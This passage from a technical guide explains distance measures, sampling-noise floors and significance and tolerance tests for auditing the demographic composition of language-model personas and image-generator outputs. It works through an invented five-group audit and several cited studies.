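The Hellinger distance also runs from 0 to 1 and stays finite when a group is missing. It compares the square roots of the groups' shares, which magnifies changes near zero. A fall from 2% to nothing adds over a hundred times as much to the sum as a rise from 60% to 62%. The audit's value is 0.058, which does not translate easily into a share of people. Like the JSD, it does not show which groups are overrepresented or underrepresented.

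The chi-square distance divides each squared difference by the reference share:

Chi-square = Σ (q − p)² ÷ p

The chi-square divergence squares each group's gap, divides it by the group's share of the reference, and sums the results. It ranges from zero to infinity, and is infinite if the outputs contain a group that the reference lacks. For the audit it is 0.025. Group E's one-point gap accounts for a fifth of that, but only 7% of the TVD. Because squaring removes the sign, erasing group E would add as much to the divergence as doubling it.

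### Ordered categories

None of these measures uses the order of the categories, which matters for age. Suppose two models each produce 10 percentage points too few people in the youngest of four age bands. One has the extra people in the next band up, and the other has them in the oldest. Both have a TVD of 0.10, and their JSDs would also be equal if the reference had equal shares in every band.

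The *earth mover's distance*, also called the Wasserstein distance, takes account of how far people have moved. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, used it to compare ratings on a five-point scale. The auditor adds up the shares from the lowest category, takes the gap between the two running totals after each category except the last, and sums the gaps without their signs:

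EMD = Σ |running total of q − running total of p|

With K ordered categories spaced one unit apart, the earth mover's distance ranges from 0 to K − 1. The two invented models score 0.10 and 0.30 because the same share of people is shifted by one band in the first and by three bands in the second.

Comparing average ages would be simpler but could miss large differences in how the ages are distributed. In an example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated how offensive a comment was. Both groups had the same average rating, but the men chose the middle of the scale, while the women's ratings were spread across it, including both ends. The earth mover's distance between the two sets of ratings is 1.0 out of a possible 4. Similarly, a model could match a population's average age while producing only young and old people.

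The distance between the Korean dataset and the April 2026 register is about 0.05 of an age band, based on the shares that Song and Hong published for six age groups. All the gaps have the same sign, so the dataset is younger than the register by that amount, or roughly half a year.

The earth mover's distance counts every step between adjacent age bands as equal, even if the bands have different widths. It also gives the same score to a dataset that is too young as to one that is too old by the same amount. It makes no sense for ethnic groups or religions, because the result would depend on the order in which someone listed them.

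### When the measures disagree

The table adds a second invented model that matches the census exactly, except that group E is missing and group A's share is 2 percentage points larger as a result.

| Measure | Range | Invented audit | Group E erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVD | 0 to 1 | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| KL, outputs from reference (nats) | 0 to infinity | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| KL, reference from outputs (nats) | 0 to infinity | 0.014 | infinite |
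| JSD (bits) | 0 to 1 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Hellinger distance | 0 to 1 | 0.058 | 0.100 |
| Chi-square distance | 0 to infinity | 0.025 | 0.021 |

TVD puts the invented audit more than three times as far from the census as the model that erased a group, while JSD puts it only half as far. TVD is the right measure for an auditor who cares about the total number of misplaced people, but one who cares most about small groups would prefer JSD.

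The columns also show why values from different measures can't be compared directly. The audit's distance is 0.070 or 0.005 depending on the measure, and even the KL of 0.013 nats becomes 0.019 in bits. Tolerances also depend on the measure. The strictest tolerance that Zheng and colleagues tried, a JSD of 0.1, is looser than it sounds. Against a reference of 50% women, it would accept a set of characters that was 84% women, which is a TVD of 0.34.

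Daskalakis and colleagues list a chain of inequalities in which the TVD is at most √2 times the Hellinger distance, which is at most the square root of KL(q‖p) in nats, which is at most the square root of the chi-square distance. For the audit, these four values are 0.070, 0.083, 0.115 and 0.157, in that order. A small chi-square distance therefore guarantees that the other distances are small, but the KL can be infinite even when the TVD is small.

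Switching measures often changes nothing important. When Song and Hong replaced TVD with the Hellinger distance and then with the Jensen–Shannon distance, the four quantities in their main comparison stayed in the same order. But none of their 204 cells was empty, so they did not test the measures on empty cells, where they differ most.

The Jensen–Shannon *distance* is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a divergence of 0.25 is a distance of 0.5. The two are easy to confuse. Zheng and colleagues point out that the distance obeys the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour, but the divergence does not. They also warn against taking the square root of an average divergence, because the result differs from the average distance.

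TVD also satisfies the triangle inequality, so switching references can change a dataset's TVD by no more than the TVD between the two references. This limit is useful when the choice of reference is in doubt. The TVD between South Korea's 2024 census of nationals and its census including foreign residents is 0.0131, so switching between them can't change any dataset's TVD by more than that. The Korean dataset's TVD changed by 0.0086.

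### Groups that disappear

Generative models omit some groups entirely often enough that the choice of measure matters in practice. *The Personality Trap* (2026) asked several language models to create people from answers to personality tests, and it reports that none of the models produced a Muslim or Jewish character.

Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, used phrases such as "a person" to generate 1,600 images with each of two models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. A classifier labelled about 96% of the Gemini people and 97% of the GPT people as white. It found no Black or Asian people in the Gemini images and no Middle Eastern people in the GPT images. The TVD between the two models is only 0.037 and the JSD is 0.028 bits, but KL is infinite in both directions because each model's images include at least one group that is absent from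 the other's.

An infinite score at least flags the missing group, but it can't be used to rank two models that both have one. It can also result from sampling, because a small batch may contain no examples of a rare group that the model sometimes produces. A common fix is to replace zeros with a small positive share, but the result then depends on the share the auditor chooses. For the model that erased group E, assuming a true share of 0.1% gives a KL(p‖q) of 0.041 nats, and assuming 0.001% gives 0.132. JSD and Hellinger distance need no such assumption, which is a good reason to prefer them when some groups are very small.

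### Merging and splitting categories

Merging categories can hide a difference and can never increase the TVD. Merging two categories leaves the TVD unchanged if both are over their reference shares or both are under. If one is over and the other under, the errors partly cancel and the TVD falls. In the invented audit, merging groups A and B reduces the TVD from 0.070 to 0.030, although no profile has changed. Merging B, C, D and E leaves it at 0.070, because none of those groups is over its share. Merging cannot increase KL, JSD, Hellinger distance or chi-square distance either.

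The Korean dataset shows how much the choice of categories can matter. Song and Hong compared the same million records with the same April 2026 register, using both coarser and finer categories.

| Categories | Number of cells | TVD |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 0.0005 |
| Province | 17 | 0.0055 |
| Age group | 6 | 0.0159 |
| Sex, age group and province | 204 | 0.0181 |
| The same, with five-year age groups | 544 | 0.0265 |
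| The same, with single years of age | 2,754 | 0.0421 |

Depending on the categories used, an auditor could correctly report a total variation distance (TVD) from the register that is close to zero or one that is 84 times larger for the same dataset. Dividing the age groups by sex left the TVD at 0.0159, because the errors for men and women had the same sign in every age group. Some of the increase at finer levels comes from sampling noise, since each cell contains fewer records. TVDs are therefore comparable only when they use the same categories, which should be as fine as the subgroups that people intend to use.

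### Errors in opposite directions

A distance shows how far a model's output is from the reference, but not in which direction. If the reference has equal shares of women and men, a model that produces 40% women and one that produces 60% both have a TVD of 0.10, and every other measure above also scores them equally. Correcting both in the same way would make one of them worse.

The image models in Balestrio's study deviated from an equal gender split in opposite directions. The classifier labelled 93.7% of the people in the Gemini images as women, compared with 29.4% in the GPT images, giving TVDs of 0.437 and 0.206. Pooling the images gives 61.5% women and a TVD of 0.115, which understates both models' distances because their deviations partly cancel.

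Opposite errors can also cancel out in a summary of a single dataset. Bae found that sex, age and labour force participation were about as strongly associated overall in the Korean dataset as in official statistics. Yet participation was 16 points too high among men under 30, partly because definitions differed, and about 13 points too low among people aged 60 and over.

### Marginal and joint composition

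The *marginal composition* is the set of shares for one trait at a time, and the *joint composition* is the set for combinations of traits, such as women in group A. As in the raking example, outputs can match the reference's marginal composition but differ greatly from its joint composition.

Suppose each ethnic group in the invented country is half women and half men, and a different model writes the following 200 profiles.

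| Combination | Expected from the census | Produced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Women in group A | 60 | 100 |
| Men in group A | 60 | 20 |
| Women in groups B to E | 40 | 0 |
| Men in groups B to E | 40 | 80 |

Half the profiles are women and 60% belong to group A, as in the census, so separate audits of sex and group would each give a TVD of zero. But every woman in the profiles belongs to group A, and the TVD for the four combinations of sex and group is 0.40. Each marginal composition merges categories of the joint one, so its TVD cannot exceed the joint TVD.

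The documentation for the Korean dataset that Bae audited states that sex, income, education and field of study influence occupation with no interactions. The dataset's marginal shares are close to official figures, with a TVD of 0.0006 for sex and a KL of 0.0037 nats for age. But women make up 39.5% of its managers, compared with 18.8% in official statistics, 24.9% of its craft workers, compared with 11.1%, and 40.9% of its clerical workers, compared with 52.8%. About 1% of its men aged 19 to 25 are on active military duty, whereas Bae estimates that the real figure for ages 19 to 22 is 26% to 29% because of conscription.

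The occupational figures depend on how Bae sorted about 2,000 job titles into official classes. After a manual review of 757 titles, women's share among managers, craft workers and plant operators was still at least twice the official figure. But the result of a pass-or-fail test for the overall link between sex and occupation changed with the sorting. Bae avoids calling the pattern unfair because a developer who deliberately aimed for less stereotyped occupations could produce the same pattern.

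A model can match marginal shares more closely without matching combinations more closely. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026), which studied survey answers instead of demographic traits, compared two ways of making a language model answer like a particular group. Training the model on the group's own writing matched the answers to individual questions better, but telling the model whom to represent reproduced the correlations between questions slightly better. Neither method came close to the correlations among real respondents.

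The main obstacle to a joint audit is often the reference. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) notes that census data typically give marginal shares, which limits what anyone can learn about combinations. If an auditor knows only that half the population is female and 40% belongs to groups B to E, women in those groups could make up anywhere from 0% to 40% of the population. Multiplying the two shares gives 20%, but this assumes that sex and ethnic group are unrelated. Zheng and colleagues make the same point about targets. They audited only marginal composition and acknowledge that a match on each trait could conceal a collapse in the combinations.

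### What to report beside the number

A distance depends on the measure and the categories, so an auditor should name both, along with the reference and, for KL, the direction and the unit. The auditor should also report the signed difference for each group, because a distance doesn't show which groups are overrepresented or underrepresented. For the invented audit, the report would give a TVD of 0.070 from the census across five ethnic groups, with differences of +7, −4, −2, 0 and −1 percentage points for groups A to E. Ratios are worth adding when some groups are small.

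A full list of errors across hundreds of cells is hard to read, so Song and Hong also report the largest error and its cell. Against the April 2026 register, the largest error was a shortfall of 0.15 percentage points among women aged 70 and over in Seoul. A map of the signed errors showed too few older people and too many young adults in and around the capital, which cannot be seen from the TVD of 0.0181. The largest error in percentage points need not be the largest in relative terms. The poststratification weights for the same comparison reached 1.235, so at least one cell had only about 81% of its official share.

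## How much distance sampling noise alone produces

In the invented audit, the total variation distance (TVD) between the observed composition and the census is 7 percentage points. A model with no drift would score zero on the same test in only about one of every 7,000 batches, because the count for every group would have to match its expected value exactly.

The noise floor is the average of these distances over many batches. Gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out in this average. If one batch has eight too many people from group A and the next has eight too few, group A's average share is correct, but both gaps add to the average distance.

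### The formula

In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) compared language models' simulated survey answers with those of real Americans. Some demographic groups had as few as 20 respondents, so even a perfect simulation would have looked inaccurate, and they needed a noise floor. Their formula for it works equally well when the sample comes from a model and the reference is a fixed set of shares.

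If q equals p, a single group's observed share varies around the reference share p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where n is the number of outputs. If n is reasonably large, the errors roughly follow a normal distribution, so the average absolute error is about √(2 ÷ π), or 0.8, times the standard error. Group A's standard error is 3.5 points, so its average gap is about 2.8 points.

The gaps of different groups are related, since an extra person in one group means a missing person in another. But the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages, so the auditor can add the average gaps anyway and halve the total:

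Expected TVD ≈ ½ × Σ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ (πn))

For groups A to E, the average gaps are 2.8, 2.2, 1.9, 1.3 and 0.8 points. They add up to 9.0, and the noise floor is half of that, 4.5 points. The observed distance of 7.0 points is above the floor, but not by much. With 2,000 profiles, the floor would be 1.4 points, and the same distance would be five times the floor.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested the formula on simulated samples. It was accurate to within 4% even with 20 respondents, and any error was an overestimate.

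Other distance measures have noise floors too. With K groups, the expected chi-square distance from sampling noise alone is exactly (K − 1) ÷ n. For the invented audit this is 0.020, and the observed value is 0.025. The expected Kullback–Leibler divergence is roughly half as large, at 0.010 nats, and the observed value is 0.013. On both measures, the ratio of the observed value to the floor is smaller than it is on TVD.

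### More cells, more noise

Finer categories raise the floor, because noise that would cancel within a broad category is counted separately. The table shows the floor for several ways of dividing the invented profiles, assuming that half the population are women, there are six equally common age bands, and neither gender nor age is related to ethnic group.

| Categories | Cells | Floor with 200 profiles (points) | Floor with 2,000 profiles (points) |
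|---|---|---|---|
| Group A and everyone else | 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Ethnic group | 5 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Ethnic group and sex | 10 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| Ethnic group, sex and age band | 60 | 18.9 | 6.0 |

Dividing the ethnic groups by sex raises the noise floor for 200 profiles above the distance observed in the audit. With 60 cells, a TVD of 19 points would not be unusual for a model with no drift.

For a given number of cells, the floor is highest when the cells are all the same size. The formula then simplifies to √((K − 1) ÷ (2πn)). For the Korean persona dataset, with a million records in 204 cells, this gives 0.0057, slightly above the 0.0051 that Song and Hong found by simulation. The simulated value is lower because South Korea's provinces vary greatly in size. The full formula also gives about 0.0051, using the published age shares, an even split by sex and rounded provincial populations, and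 assuming the three traits are independent.

The simplified formula is also useful when the cell shares are not available. With age split into single years, the Korean dataset had 2,754 cells and a TVD of 0.0421 from the resident register. The floor for that many cells cannot be much above 0.021, so sampling noise does not explain the whole distance.

### Simulating the floor and reporting it

An auditor can also find the floor by simulation:

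1. Take the reference shares as the true output composition.
2. Draw n labels at random from them.
3. Calculate the distance between the drawn labels and the reference.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times. Song and Hong did so 10,000 times.

This gives the spread of distances as well as their average. In the invented audit, a model with no drift would have an average distance of 4.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. The observed 7.0 is about 1.3 standard deviations above that average, which is high but not extraordinary.

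A simulation can also include whatever the auditor later does to the data. When Song and Hong raked the Korean dataset to the 2024 census of nationals, they raked each simulated dataset the same way. This lowered the range covering 95% of the simulated distances from 0.0045–0.0057 to 0.0042–0.0054. The raked dataset's distance was 0.0054, which is at the top of the new range but would have been unremarkable in the old one.

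The simulation assumes that outputs are independent. If a model tends to repeat itself, the true floor can be higher.

If the reference is a sample, such as outputs from an earlier version, both samples contribute noise. If the two samples are the same size, the floor rises by a factor of √2, from 4.5 to 6.4 points in the invented audit. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, measured a "self-noise floor" by comparing a language model with an independent copy of itself. They were studying whether different software changes the same model's output, and their noise came from inconsistencies in the probabilities the software returned. As they averaged more repeated queries, the estimated distance between two settings that ran the same underlying code kept falling with the floor, while the distance between two settings that really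 differed levelled off above it.

A demographic audit can also test for drift by increasing the sample size. With 2,000 profiles, the measured distance should fall to around 1.4 points if the hypothetical model has no drift, but stay close to 7 points if that is the true distance.

Whichever method an auditor uses, the report should give the floor beside the distance. For the invented audit, it would give a TVD of 0.070 and a floor of 0.045, for five ethnic groups and 200 profiles. The sample size n is the number of labelled outputs, so refusals raise the floor. A model that refuses half of its requests has a floor about 1.4 times as high as one that refuses none, and it can look further from the census even if the people it portrays have the same composition.

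### Subtracting the floor

Subtracting the floor from the distance gives a poor estimate of the real drift when the drift is large, so the remaining 2.5 points may not be the real drift. The subtraction is correct on average when there is no drift, although about half of the results will then be negative.

Suppose the invented model's true output composition is the one observed, so the true distance is 7.0 points. Batches of 200 from this model would have an average distance of about 8.0 points, only one point too high. Group A's true share is about two standard errors above its census share, so noise rarely pushes it below the census share, and the upward and downward errors in its gap almost cancel. Subtracting the full noise floor of 4.5 points from 8.0 would leave 3.5 points, half the true distance.

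Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge this over-correction in their own results. Where they needed an exact correction, they used the sum of the squared gaps instead of the absolute ones. The expected value of that sum is the true value plus a noise term that an auditor can estimate from the sample. In the invented audit the sum is 0.0070, of which noise accounts for about 0.0026, leaving 0.0044. However, a squared distance doesn't translate into a share of people, and taking its square root brings some of the bias back.

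### Why a bootstrap adds more bias

The *bootstrap* is a common way to calculate a confidence interval. The auditor draws 200 profiles at random from the 200 observed ones, with replacement, so that some profiles appear several times and others not at all. The auditor repeats this thousands of times, recalculates the result for each batch, and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of those results as the interval.

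Resampling works well for a single group's share. For a distance, it adds more sampling noise to data that already contain some. The invented audit's resampled batches would have an average distance of about 8.0 points, above the observed 7.0, which itself tends to be too high. The problem is worse without drift, when the true distance is zero but the observed distance would average 4.5 points and the resampled distance 6.4. The interval would almost never include zero, because a resampled batch almost never matches the reference exactly.

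The auditor could subtract the upward shift as an estimate of the bias, which gives 6.0 points for the invented audit. But when the true distance is near zero, this correction removes only 1.9 of the 4.5 points of bias. Two defensible corrections thus give 2.5 and 6.0 points for the same data, and 200 profiles are too few to choose between them.

*DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested several estimates on simulated data with 11 categories and 64 outputs from each of two models. A false alarm is a 95% interval that excludes zero when the models do not differ, which should happen about 5% of the time.

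| Estimate | Average result with no true difference | False alarms | Average error with a true difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected TVD | 0.197 | 98% | +0.071 |
| TVD minus the floor | 0.008 | 56% | −0.034 |
| Cross-fit TVD | 0.001 | 5% | −0.029 |

Subtracting the noise floor removed almost all of the bias when there was no difference, but overcorrected when there was one. More than half of the intervals for the subtracted distance still falsely indicated a difference, probably in large part because bootstrap resampling adds noise on top of the original sampling noise. Yin and colleagues therefore use the subtracted distance only to rank models.

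The cross-fit estimate avoids the problem by splitting the outputs into two halves. The auditor uses the first half only to record which groups are above and below the reference, then measures the gaps in the second half, counting each as positive if it is in the recorded direction and negative otherwise. The auditor then swaps the halves, repeats the process, and averages the two results. If there is no drift, the recorded directions are random, so the gaps cancel out on average. If there is a small drift, the auditor will sometimes record the wrong direction from the first half, so this estimate also comes out somewhat low.

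### How much better an estimator can be

The plug-in method estimates a distance by putting the observed shares straight into its formula. *Minimax Estimation of the L_1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) derives how far any other method could improve on it for the L₁ distance, which is twice the TVD. In the worst case, the plug-in method's typical error is proportional to √(K ÷ n), where K is the number of cells and n is the number of outputs, so it is reliable only if there are many more outputs than cells.

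The difficulty comes from the absolute value, which has a corner where a group's share equals its reference. When an observed share is close to the reference, Jiao and colleagues replace the corner with a smooth polynomial that they can estimate without bias. With n outputs, their method does about as well as the plug-in method does with n × ln(n) outputs, and no method can improve on that rate. For 200 outputs, that is about 1,060, though this is only a rough guide because the result ignores constant factors.

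They also show that the easier fix of smoothing the observed shares first, for instance by adding a small number to every count, does essentially no better than the plug-in method in the worst case if the smoothing ignores the reference. For five ethnic groups, generating more outputs is simpler than using the polynomial method. The polynomial method is more attractive when there are thousands of cells or each output is expensive.

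### Averages over many prompts

Auditors often calculate a distance for each prompt and report the mean. Averaging reduces the scatter but doesn't remove the upward bias, because sampling noise raises the expected distance for every prompt. Suppose the invented audit covered 100 prompts with 200 profiles each, and the model had not drifted. The mean distance would still be about 4.5 points, with a standard error of 0.2, so a reader who compared it with zero would feel certain that the model had drifted.

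Adding the counts from all 100 prompts before calculating the distance would lower the distance that sampling noise alone produces to about 0.45 points. But opposite errors on different prompts would then cancel out.

Yin and colleagues' main experiment shows how large this effect can be. They compared fast image generators with the slower models they replace, mostly on the colours of objects, across 192 prompts with 64 images from each model. To estimate the noise floor for a prompt, they repeatedly drew two random sets of 64 from the slower model's own labels and measured the distance between them. Subtracting the floor reduced the mean TVD from 0.204 to 0.054 for LCM, one of the fast models, and from 0.454 to 0.303 for NitroFusion-4, another. The floor was about 0.15 in both cases, and removing it raised the ratio of NitroFusion-4's distance to LCM's from about two to more than five.

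They also ran a smaller test of perceived skin tone on 32 occupations. After subtraction, the mean distance was 0.111 for Turbo, 0.038 for LCM and 0.016 for Lightning. LCM's interval runs from 0.008 to 0.069. The lower end is above zero, but only by about as much as the bias that remained after subtraction in their simulations, so the evidence that LCM changed skin tones is weak. The evidence for Turbo is stronger because its interval starts at 0.072.

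### An audit of three image generators

In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) averaged distances over prompts without subtracting a noise floor. Their prompts, such as "A person from Baltimore", covered 50 occupations, 50 American places and 50 surnames, and they generated 100 images per prompt with each of three models. An AI classifier labelled every image as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. The researchers then compared each group's share of a prompt's images with US census data for that occupation, place or surname.

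| Mean TVD | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |
| 95% interval, all prompts | 0.309–0.320 | 0.311–0.322 | 0.448–0.462 |

With 100 images and five categories, the floor for any prompt is at most about 0.080. Every mean in the table is more than three times that, so sampling noise cannot explain the distances. Errors in the labels could explain part of them. Sampling bias never exceeds the floor by much, and is usually well below the floor at distances this large. The true averages for Flux and Imagen are therefore probably between 0.23 and 0.31.

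The gap of 0.14 between Stable Diffusion and the other two models is also larger than sampling bias could create. Stable Diffusion is the furthest from the census in all three prompt categories.

The difference between 0.310 and 0.312 is too small to show whether Flux or Imagen is closer to the census. Mucher and colleagues describe Flux as the closest, followed closely by Imagen, but Flux is closer only for places. Even if these 150 prompts are the only ones of interest, image sampling alone could give each mean a standard error of up to 0.004, twice the difference between the models. If the prompts represent a wider set of occupations, places and surnames, the standard errors are about 0.014 and 0.013, because the distances vary so much from prompt to prompt. The amount of upward bias could also differ slightly between the two models.

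Results for individual prompts are harder to interpret because each uses only 100 images per model. For "software developer", Mucher and colleagues report a "cumulative" TVD of 0.25. If that is the sum for the three models, the average is 0.083, which is close to what sampling noise alone could produce.

They also report that surnames such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim have TVDs below 0.1 for all three models, and they link this accuracy to the names' clear association with a national origin. But a low TVD is weaker evidence of accuracy when most people with a name belong to one racial group. For a hypothetical surname with 95% of bearers in one group and the rest spread evenly over the other four, a generator that matched these shares perfectly would have an average TVD of about 0.026 in samples of 100. A generator that assigned everyone with the name to the majority group would have a TVD of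 0.05. Both are below 0.1, so the threshold can't distinguish an accurate generator from one that never produces a minority bearer of the name.

Flux's overall mean in the table, 0.310, is oddly close to the bottom of its interval, 0.309 to 0.320. All 12 means in the full results, three overall and nine for the separate categories, are closer to the lower end of their interval than to the upper end. Mucher and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the intervals, and the page for their public tool, the University of Virginia's *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias*, does not explain it either. The tool generates 15,000 images for a full audit.

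The interval widths rule out the possibility that Mucher and colleagues resampled the prompts. Doing so would have made Flux's overall interval about 0.056 wide instead of 0.011, and its surname interval about 0.13 wide instead of 0.013. The narrow intervals are more consistent with resampling the 100 images within each prompt. A plain bootstrap of that kind would also shift the intervals upward, as in the invented audit, which would explain why the means are near the bottom of them. This is an inference from the published figures, and another method could have produced the same pattern.

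If the inference is right, reflecting the interval around the mean would offset the bootstrap's extra bias. Flux's interval would then run from 0.300 to 0.311. This interval would still not fully correct for the upward bias in the mean itself, and it would apply only to these 150 prompts.

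## Testing whether a difference is real, and how many outputs that takes

In the invented audit, the distance from the census is 7.0 percentage points, while sampling alone would produce 4.5 on average. A significance test measures how unusual such a result would be for a model with no drift. Several tests are available, and their results can differ.

### One group

An exact binomial test checks a single group's share without approximation. If the model matched the census, each profile would have a 60% chance of belonging to group A, so the auditor can calculate the probability of every count from 0 to 200. The p-value is the total probability of all counts that are no more likely than the observed 134. Here, those are the counts of 134 or more and 105 or fewer, which gives a p-value of 4.3%.

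Another common definition includes every count at least 14 away from the expected 120, which adds the count of 106 and raises the p-value to 5.1%. Both definitions are reasonable, but their p-values fall on opposite sides of the usual 5% threshold, which is a good reason not to treat it as a sharp boundary. For group E, which has two profiles instead of four, the first definition gives a p-value of 45%.

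### All groups together

The *chi-square goodness-of-fit test* covers every group at once, so the auditor doesn't have to single one out after seeing the counts. The test statistic is

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

For groups A to E, the chi-square statistic is 1.63 + 1.68 + 0.62 + 0 + 1.00 = 4.93, which is the chi-square distance multiplied by the number of outputs. The test has four *degrees of freedom*, because once the auditor knows four of the counts, the total of 200 determines the fifth. For a model with no drift, the statistic averages 4, and about 29% of batches would give 4.93 or more, so the p-value is about 0.29. The audit provides little evidence of drift.

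The auditor could also use the total variation distance (TVD) as the test statistic and simulate how often a model with no drift reaches 7.0 points. The p-value would then be roughly 0.11, lower than the other test's because the TVD gives more weight to large groups, and the largest gap is in group A. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* that when the reference is equal shares, a simple cut-off on the observed TVD needs about as few outputs as any possible test. Neither p-value is significant here, but an auditor who calculates both and reports the smaller one will raise too many false alarms, so the plan should specify the test before anyone sees the data.

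The chi-square p-value is approximate and can be wrong when expected counts are small. A common rule of thumb is that each group should have at least five expected outputs, and group E has four. Suppose the auditor had only ten profiles: five from group A, two from B, one from C, none from D and two from E. The statistic is 17.0 and the approximate p-value is 0.2%. But a model that matched the census would produce two or more group E profiles in 1.6% of such batches, and all of those batches would have a statistic at least this large. The true p-value is therefore at least 1.6%, more than eight times the approximate one.

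An *exact multinomial test* avoids the problem by adding up the probabilities of all the tables at least as extreme as the observed one. Checking every table is slow, because there are about 70 million ways to divide 200 profiles among five groups. *A Simple Algorithm for Exact Multinomial Tests* (2020) describes a shortcut that starts near the expected counts and works outwards, since the less extreme tables are relatively few and lie close to those counts.

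### When the reference is also a sample

The tests above treat the census shares as exact. If the reference is a batch from an earlier version of the model, the auditor needs a *two-sample test*, which allows for sampling noise in both batches. Suppose the earlier version had produced 120, 38, 26, 12 and 4 profiles, exactly the counts expected from the census. The auditor pools the two batches, finds 254 group A profiles among 400, and so expects 127 in each. Repeating this for every group and adding up the terms for both batches gives a statistic of 2.7 and a p-value of about 0.61, which is weaker evidence of a difference than the census test gave for the same gaps.

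Survey figures fall between these two cases. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) allows an auditor to treat an estimated target as exact only if its error is much smaller than the audit's own sampling error. A national census usually meets this condition, but a survey of a few hundred engineers may not.

### A non-significant result is not a match

A chi-square test on 200 profiles can miss a real difference, so a p-value of 0.29 does not show that the model matches the census. The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. If the model's true composition were the one observed, with a TVD of 0.07, the test would find a significant difference only about 39% of the time. Reaching 80% power, a common standard, would take about 480 profiles.

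*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared faces from four Western and four Chinese image generators with the world population. The average TVD for gender was about 0.35 for the Western models and 0.19 for the Chinese ones. The p-value for this difference was 0.20, and Wei and colleagues concluded that the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. But the test had very little chance of detecting a regional difference, because there are only 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four. It could have reached significance only if every model from one region had been further from the world population than every model from the other.

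The opposite mistake is to treat low power as evidence of a difference. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) examined gender bias in essays that students wrote with help from a language model, using about 20 essays per gender in each condition. With a neutral model, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations, far below the 0.875 that the study could reliably detect. The paper attributes the non-significant result to low power "rather than absent bias", but the sample is too small to tell which explanation is right.

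Some researchers use the chi-square test to confirm that a synthetic population is representative. In *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, Wu, Han and Ren (2025) created 1,000 AI agents to stand in for the residents of an American county and used chi-square tests to compare the agents' demographics with the census. The agents probably resemble the county, because the researchers drew their traits from a distribution fitted to census figures. That is better evidence of a match than a test that failed to find a difference.

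### With enough outputs, every model fails

If the auditor generated 2,000 profiles and found the same shares, every term in the chi-square sum would be ten times larger, giving a statistic of 49.3 and a p-value of about five in ten billion. The drift would be beyond reasonable doubt, though its estimated size would be the same.

With enough outputs, a test will detect even a trivial drift. If a model gave group A 61% instead of 60% and group B 18% instead of 19%, about 17,000 outputs would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power. A real model is unlikely to match a census exactly, so the result of a test for exact equality depends mostly on how many outputs the auditor collected. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) note in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* that statisticians have long criticised null hypotheses of this kind.

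Wei and colleagues ran 24 chi-square tests, one for each combination of eight models and three traits, with 1,000 images per model. Of these, 23 were significant, including the tests for race in Proteus's faces, where the TVD is 0.81, and gender in Kolors's faces, where it is 0.04. A significant result therefore doesn't show whether the difference is large or small. The Kolors statistic is 4.93, the same as in the invented audit, but the p-value is 0.026 instead of 0.29 because a test with only two gender categories has one degree of freedom.

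Song and Hong ran no significance tests on the Korean persona dataset, reasoning that its million records are a fixed set and not a random sample.

### Testing against a tolerance

The auditor can instead fix a tolerance in advance and test whether the distance exceeds it. The data can then support either answer. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction between detection and certification when examining claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original.

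For a single group, the auditor can run two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the group's share is above its reference share by at least the tolerance, and the other tests whether it is below by at least that much. The model passes if the auditor can reject both. With a 5% threshold for each test, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the tolerance. The table shows this for group A, which is 7 points above its census share.

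| Profiles | 90% interval for the difference (points) | Tolerance of 5 points | Tolerance of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 to 12.5 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2,000 | 5.3 to 8.7 | Exceeded | Met |

With 2,000 profiles, the model fails a test of exact equality but passes a test with a tolerance of 10 points, and its difference from the reference is demonstrably larger than 5 points. With a tolerance, collecting more outputs no longer always pushes the result toward failure, but the auditor has to justify the tolerance.

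An audit also needs a rule for undecided cases. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) argues that in a regulatory audit the firm should have to show that its model is within tolerance, so an undecided model fails. When an auditor wants to certify a violation, Tang and colleagues instead presume that the model is within tolerance, because a false accusation can be harmful. An undecided model is then not found in violation. For early warnings, where a missed problem may do more harm than a false alarm, they offer more sensitive tests that raise more false alarms near the tolerance. With 200 profiles and a tolerance of 10 points, the invented model would fail the regulatory audit but would not be found in violation under Tang and colleagues' rule. A firm has a reason to pay for more outputs if it bears the burden of proof, but may prefer a small audit if it doesn't.

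Testing the TVD for the whole composition is harder, because many different compositions lie at exactly the tolerance. Bastian, Dette and Koletzko (2023), in *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions*, provide a method. They developed it for two samples, but it adapts easily to a fixed reference:

1. Calculate the observed distance. If it is at or above the tolerance, the model doesn't pass.
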